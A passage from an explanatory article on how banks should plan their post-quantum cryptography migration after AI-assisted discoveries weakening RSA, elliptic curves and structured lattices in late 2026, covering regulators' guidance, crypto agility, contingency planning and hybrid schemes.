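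This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. An algorithm that needed a quantum computer one-tenth the size might also have prompted a warning, because officials already worried about quantum computers. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That is broader than Valsorda's guess, but Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the discovery, and Cloudflare sells security services.

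If Valsorda is right, it is more urgent for a bank to convert a website that agrees on keys with P-256 than one that uses RSA-2048, but if Prince's assumption is right, both are urgent.

Secrecy gives banks some time to prepare, but probably less than they need. With an ordinary software flaw, the supplier can have a fix ready before anyone outside hears about it. But replacing encryption takes years, and other people with similar AI models may make the same discovery in the meantime. In July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview recovered usable signing keys from two test keys for HAWK, a lattice signature method that NIST was considering. Another team using GPT-5.6 independently attacked HAWK by a different mathematical method, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

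Even the title of Anthropic's main lattice paper came out early. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recounts that a cryptocurrency executive posted a scrambled version of the title so he could later prove that he had known. Somebody then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched.

### What the Bank told lenders

The Bank of England's new Systemic Resilience Council first met on the same Wednesday. Two days later, Reuters reported that the Bank had told lenders to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed people briefed on the discussions. The News International wrote that the migration was expected to cover financial market infrastructures and important suppliers such as cloud companies, as well as lenders.

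Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for the Bank's exact words, but the message fits its earlier public actions. The Bank was also pressing firms before the week's news, so the discoveries can't be the only reason for its urgency. Early on 30 November, hours before Anthropic's papers came out, *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reported that the Bank had stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable.

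### RSA keys that fell without a quantum computer

Two engineers had already used AI to set factoring records that autumn. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the public record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude on 19 September. The AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines, and didn't need a new mathematical method.

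The usual formula for the best known factoring method suggests that a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit key takes roughly a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one, so these records don't make it feasible to break RSA-2048.

In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in old 1,024-bit RSA systems. One makes it possible to get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Exploiting them does not appear to require a quantum computer. Public websites stopped using keys this short more than ten years ago,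 but a bank may still have some in old equipment.

| Discovery | What it affects | Quantum computer needed? | Practical danger in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring records, September | RSA keys of up to 896 bits | No | Real for short keys still in use |
| Google DeepMind's findings, November | 1,024-bit RSA | Apparently not | Limited to old systems |
| Anthropic's attack, 30 November | Structured lattices | Yes | None at the sizes in use |
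| Unpublished discoveries | Some systems in use | Not disclosed | Not "immediate and widespread", officials said |

### Planning for a mathematical surprise

A bank that uses Mosca's inequality should now count the years until anybody can break its encryption by any method, not only with a quantum computer. That number is harder to forecast, because a mathematical discovery needs no visible build-up of hardware. If the discovery works on ordinary computers, many attackers could use it as soon as they learn how, whereas the first large quantum computer would probably have one owner with many targets to choose from.

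How quickly a bank can replace its encryption then matters as much as when it finishes the first migration. The bank with RSA code in 300 separate programs would need 18 weeks for an emergency replacement, even with 50 engineers working on nothing else. If it had a central encryption service, most of the work would be testing.

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines cryptographic agility to include keeping operations running during such a change. A bank's contingency plan should therefore cover the days before the replacement is ready. For a payment link, the bank could decide in advance who may order a switch, which method to use next, and how staff would confirm large payments if they couldn't trust signatures. It could also switch a test link to the backup method and time the switch, which might reveal before an emergency that one of its suppliers can't switch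 at all.

Some equipment will have no second method. The bank needs to know where that equipment is, and whether it can be isolated or replaced, before deciding how long the service could safely run.

### Could the replacements prove weak too?

An obvious objection is that banks are hurrying towards methods that may also fail. When NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, Aaronson asked why it would "dance on the ledge" instead of using less structured lattices, which need larger keys. FrodoKEM, a well-known method that uses unstructured lattices, has a public key of 15,632 bytes, about 13 times as large as that of ML-KEM-768, which offers comparable security.

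Several results from 2026 support the objection. In addition to Anthropic's attack and the broken HAWK test keys, CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. In August, according to the security company Keyfactor, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun also published a quasi-polynomial-time method for distinguishing public keys from random data in Classic McEliece, an older alternative to lattice-based encryption. The result had no immediate effect on Classic McEliece's security.

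But most of these results are a long way from breaking anything a bank would use. HAWK was only a candidate, and the test keys were for HAWK-256, a small version. Some alarms have also been false. Keyfactor describes an earlier argument that seemed to threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA until Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved about two weeks later that it couldn't lead to an efficient attack. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice methods with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

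Waiting would also leave a bank using methods with worse known weaknesses. A quantum computer could break RSA-2048 with billions of operations, and a billion is only about 2³⁰. CIRG therefore recommends continuing the transition and choosing the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means a public key of 1,568 bytes instead of 1,184, a small burden on most connections.

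Hybrids give further protection. If two methods each had a 5% chance of failing within ten years, and failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. The real chance is probably higher, because people can use the same AI models to search for weaknesses in both. Many hybrids pair ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve, the method Valsorda suspects. Even if he is right, an attacker would still have to break ML-KEM to read the session.

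A wider choice of standards would help more in the long run. NIST already has a signature standard that doesn't use lattices, SLH-DSA, though its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long. In 2025 it chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to give priority to more such alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

Ryan advised organisations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change is a greater risk than the new attack. The NSA's call for speed is consistent with this advice because it concerns systems that still use the old methods. A bank could leave its new hybrid connections alone and move engineers to the systems it hasn't converted.

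### Which deadlines changed?

The published deadlines for British firms did not change, even after the council's meeting. Business Quarter reported that the NCSC wanted organisations with valuable data or critical systems to prioritise migration before January 2031, almost a year before the timetable's date for high-priority systems. But it described this as a repeat of existing advice.

| Date or request | Before 30 November | By 5 December |
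|---|---|---|
| NCSC timetable | Stages ending in 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Same |
| Bank of England, for the most important firms | Ahead of the NCSC's dates | As soon as possible, according to Reuters; no date |
| PRA, for banks and insurers | Not part of the FPC's migration advice | Prepare contingency plans; no date |
| US federal agencies' most important systems | 2030 for key agreement, 2031 for signatures | Same |
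| New US national security systems | Quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 | Same |

The US purchasing rule for new national security systems existed before the discoveries, and in June President Trump had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035. The dates can look like a response to the discoveries because the NSA issued its warning 30 days before the purchasing rule takes effect.
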